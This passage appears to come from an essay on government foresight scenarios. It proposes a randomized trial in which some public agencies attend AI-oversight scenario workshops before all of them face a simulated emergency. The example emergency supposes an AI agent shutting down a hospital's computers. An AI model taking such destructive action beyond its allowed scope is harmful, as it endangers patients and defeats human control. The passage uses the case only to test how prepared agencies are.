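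The defence is reasonable, but it makes a testable claim. The Government Office for Science reports regular demand for its scenarios, but this does not show that departments are better prepared after using them. A trial could randomly assign ten of 20 public agencies to a scenario workshop on AI oversight. The other ten would spend the same time on an ordinary briefing and have their workshop a year later.

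Three months after the first workshops, all 20 agencies would face a simulated emergency that none of the scenarios had described, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers. Observers who didn't know which agencies had used scenarios would record how long staff took to work out who had the legal power to act, how many workable options they considered, and whether they changed course when new facts contradicted their plan. If the first ten agencies did clearly better, the defenders would have good evidence. Repeating the exercise just before the second group's workshops would show whether the benefit lasts.
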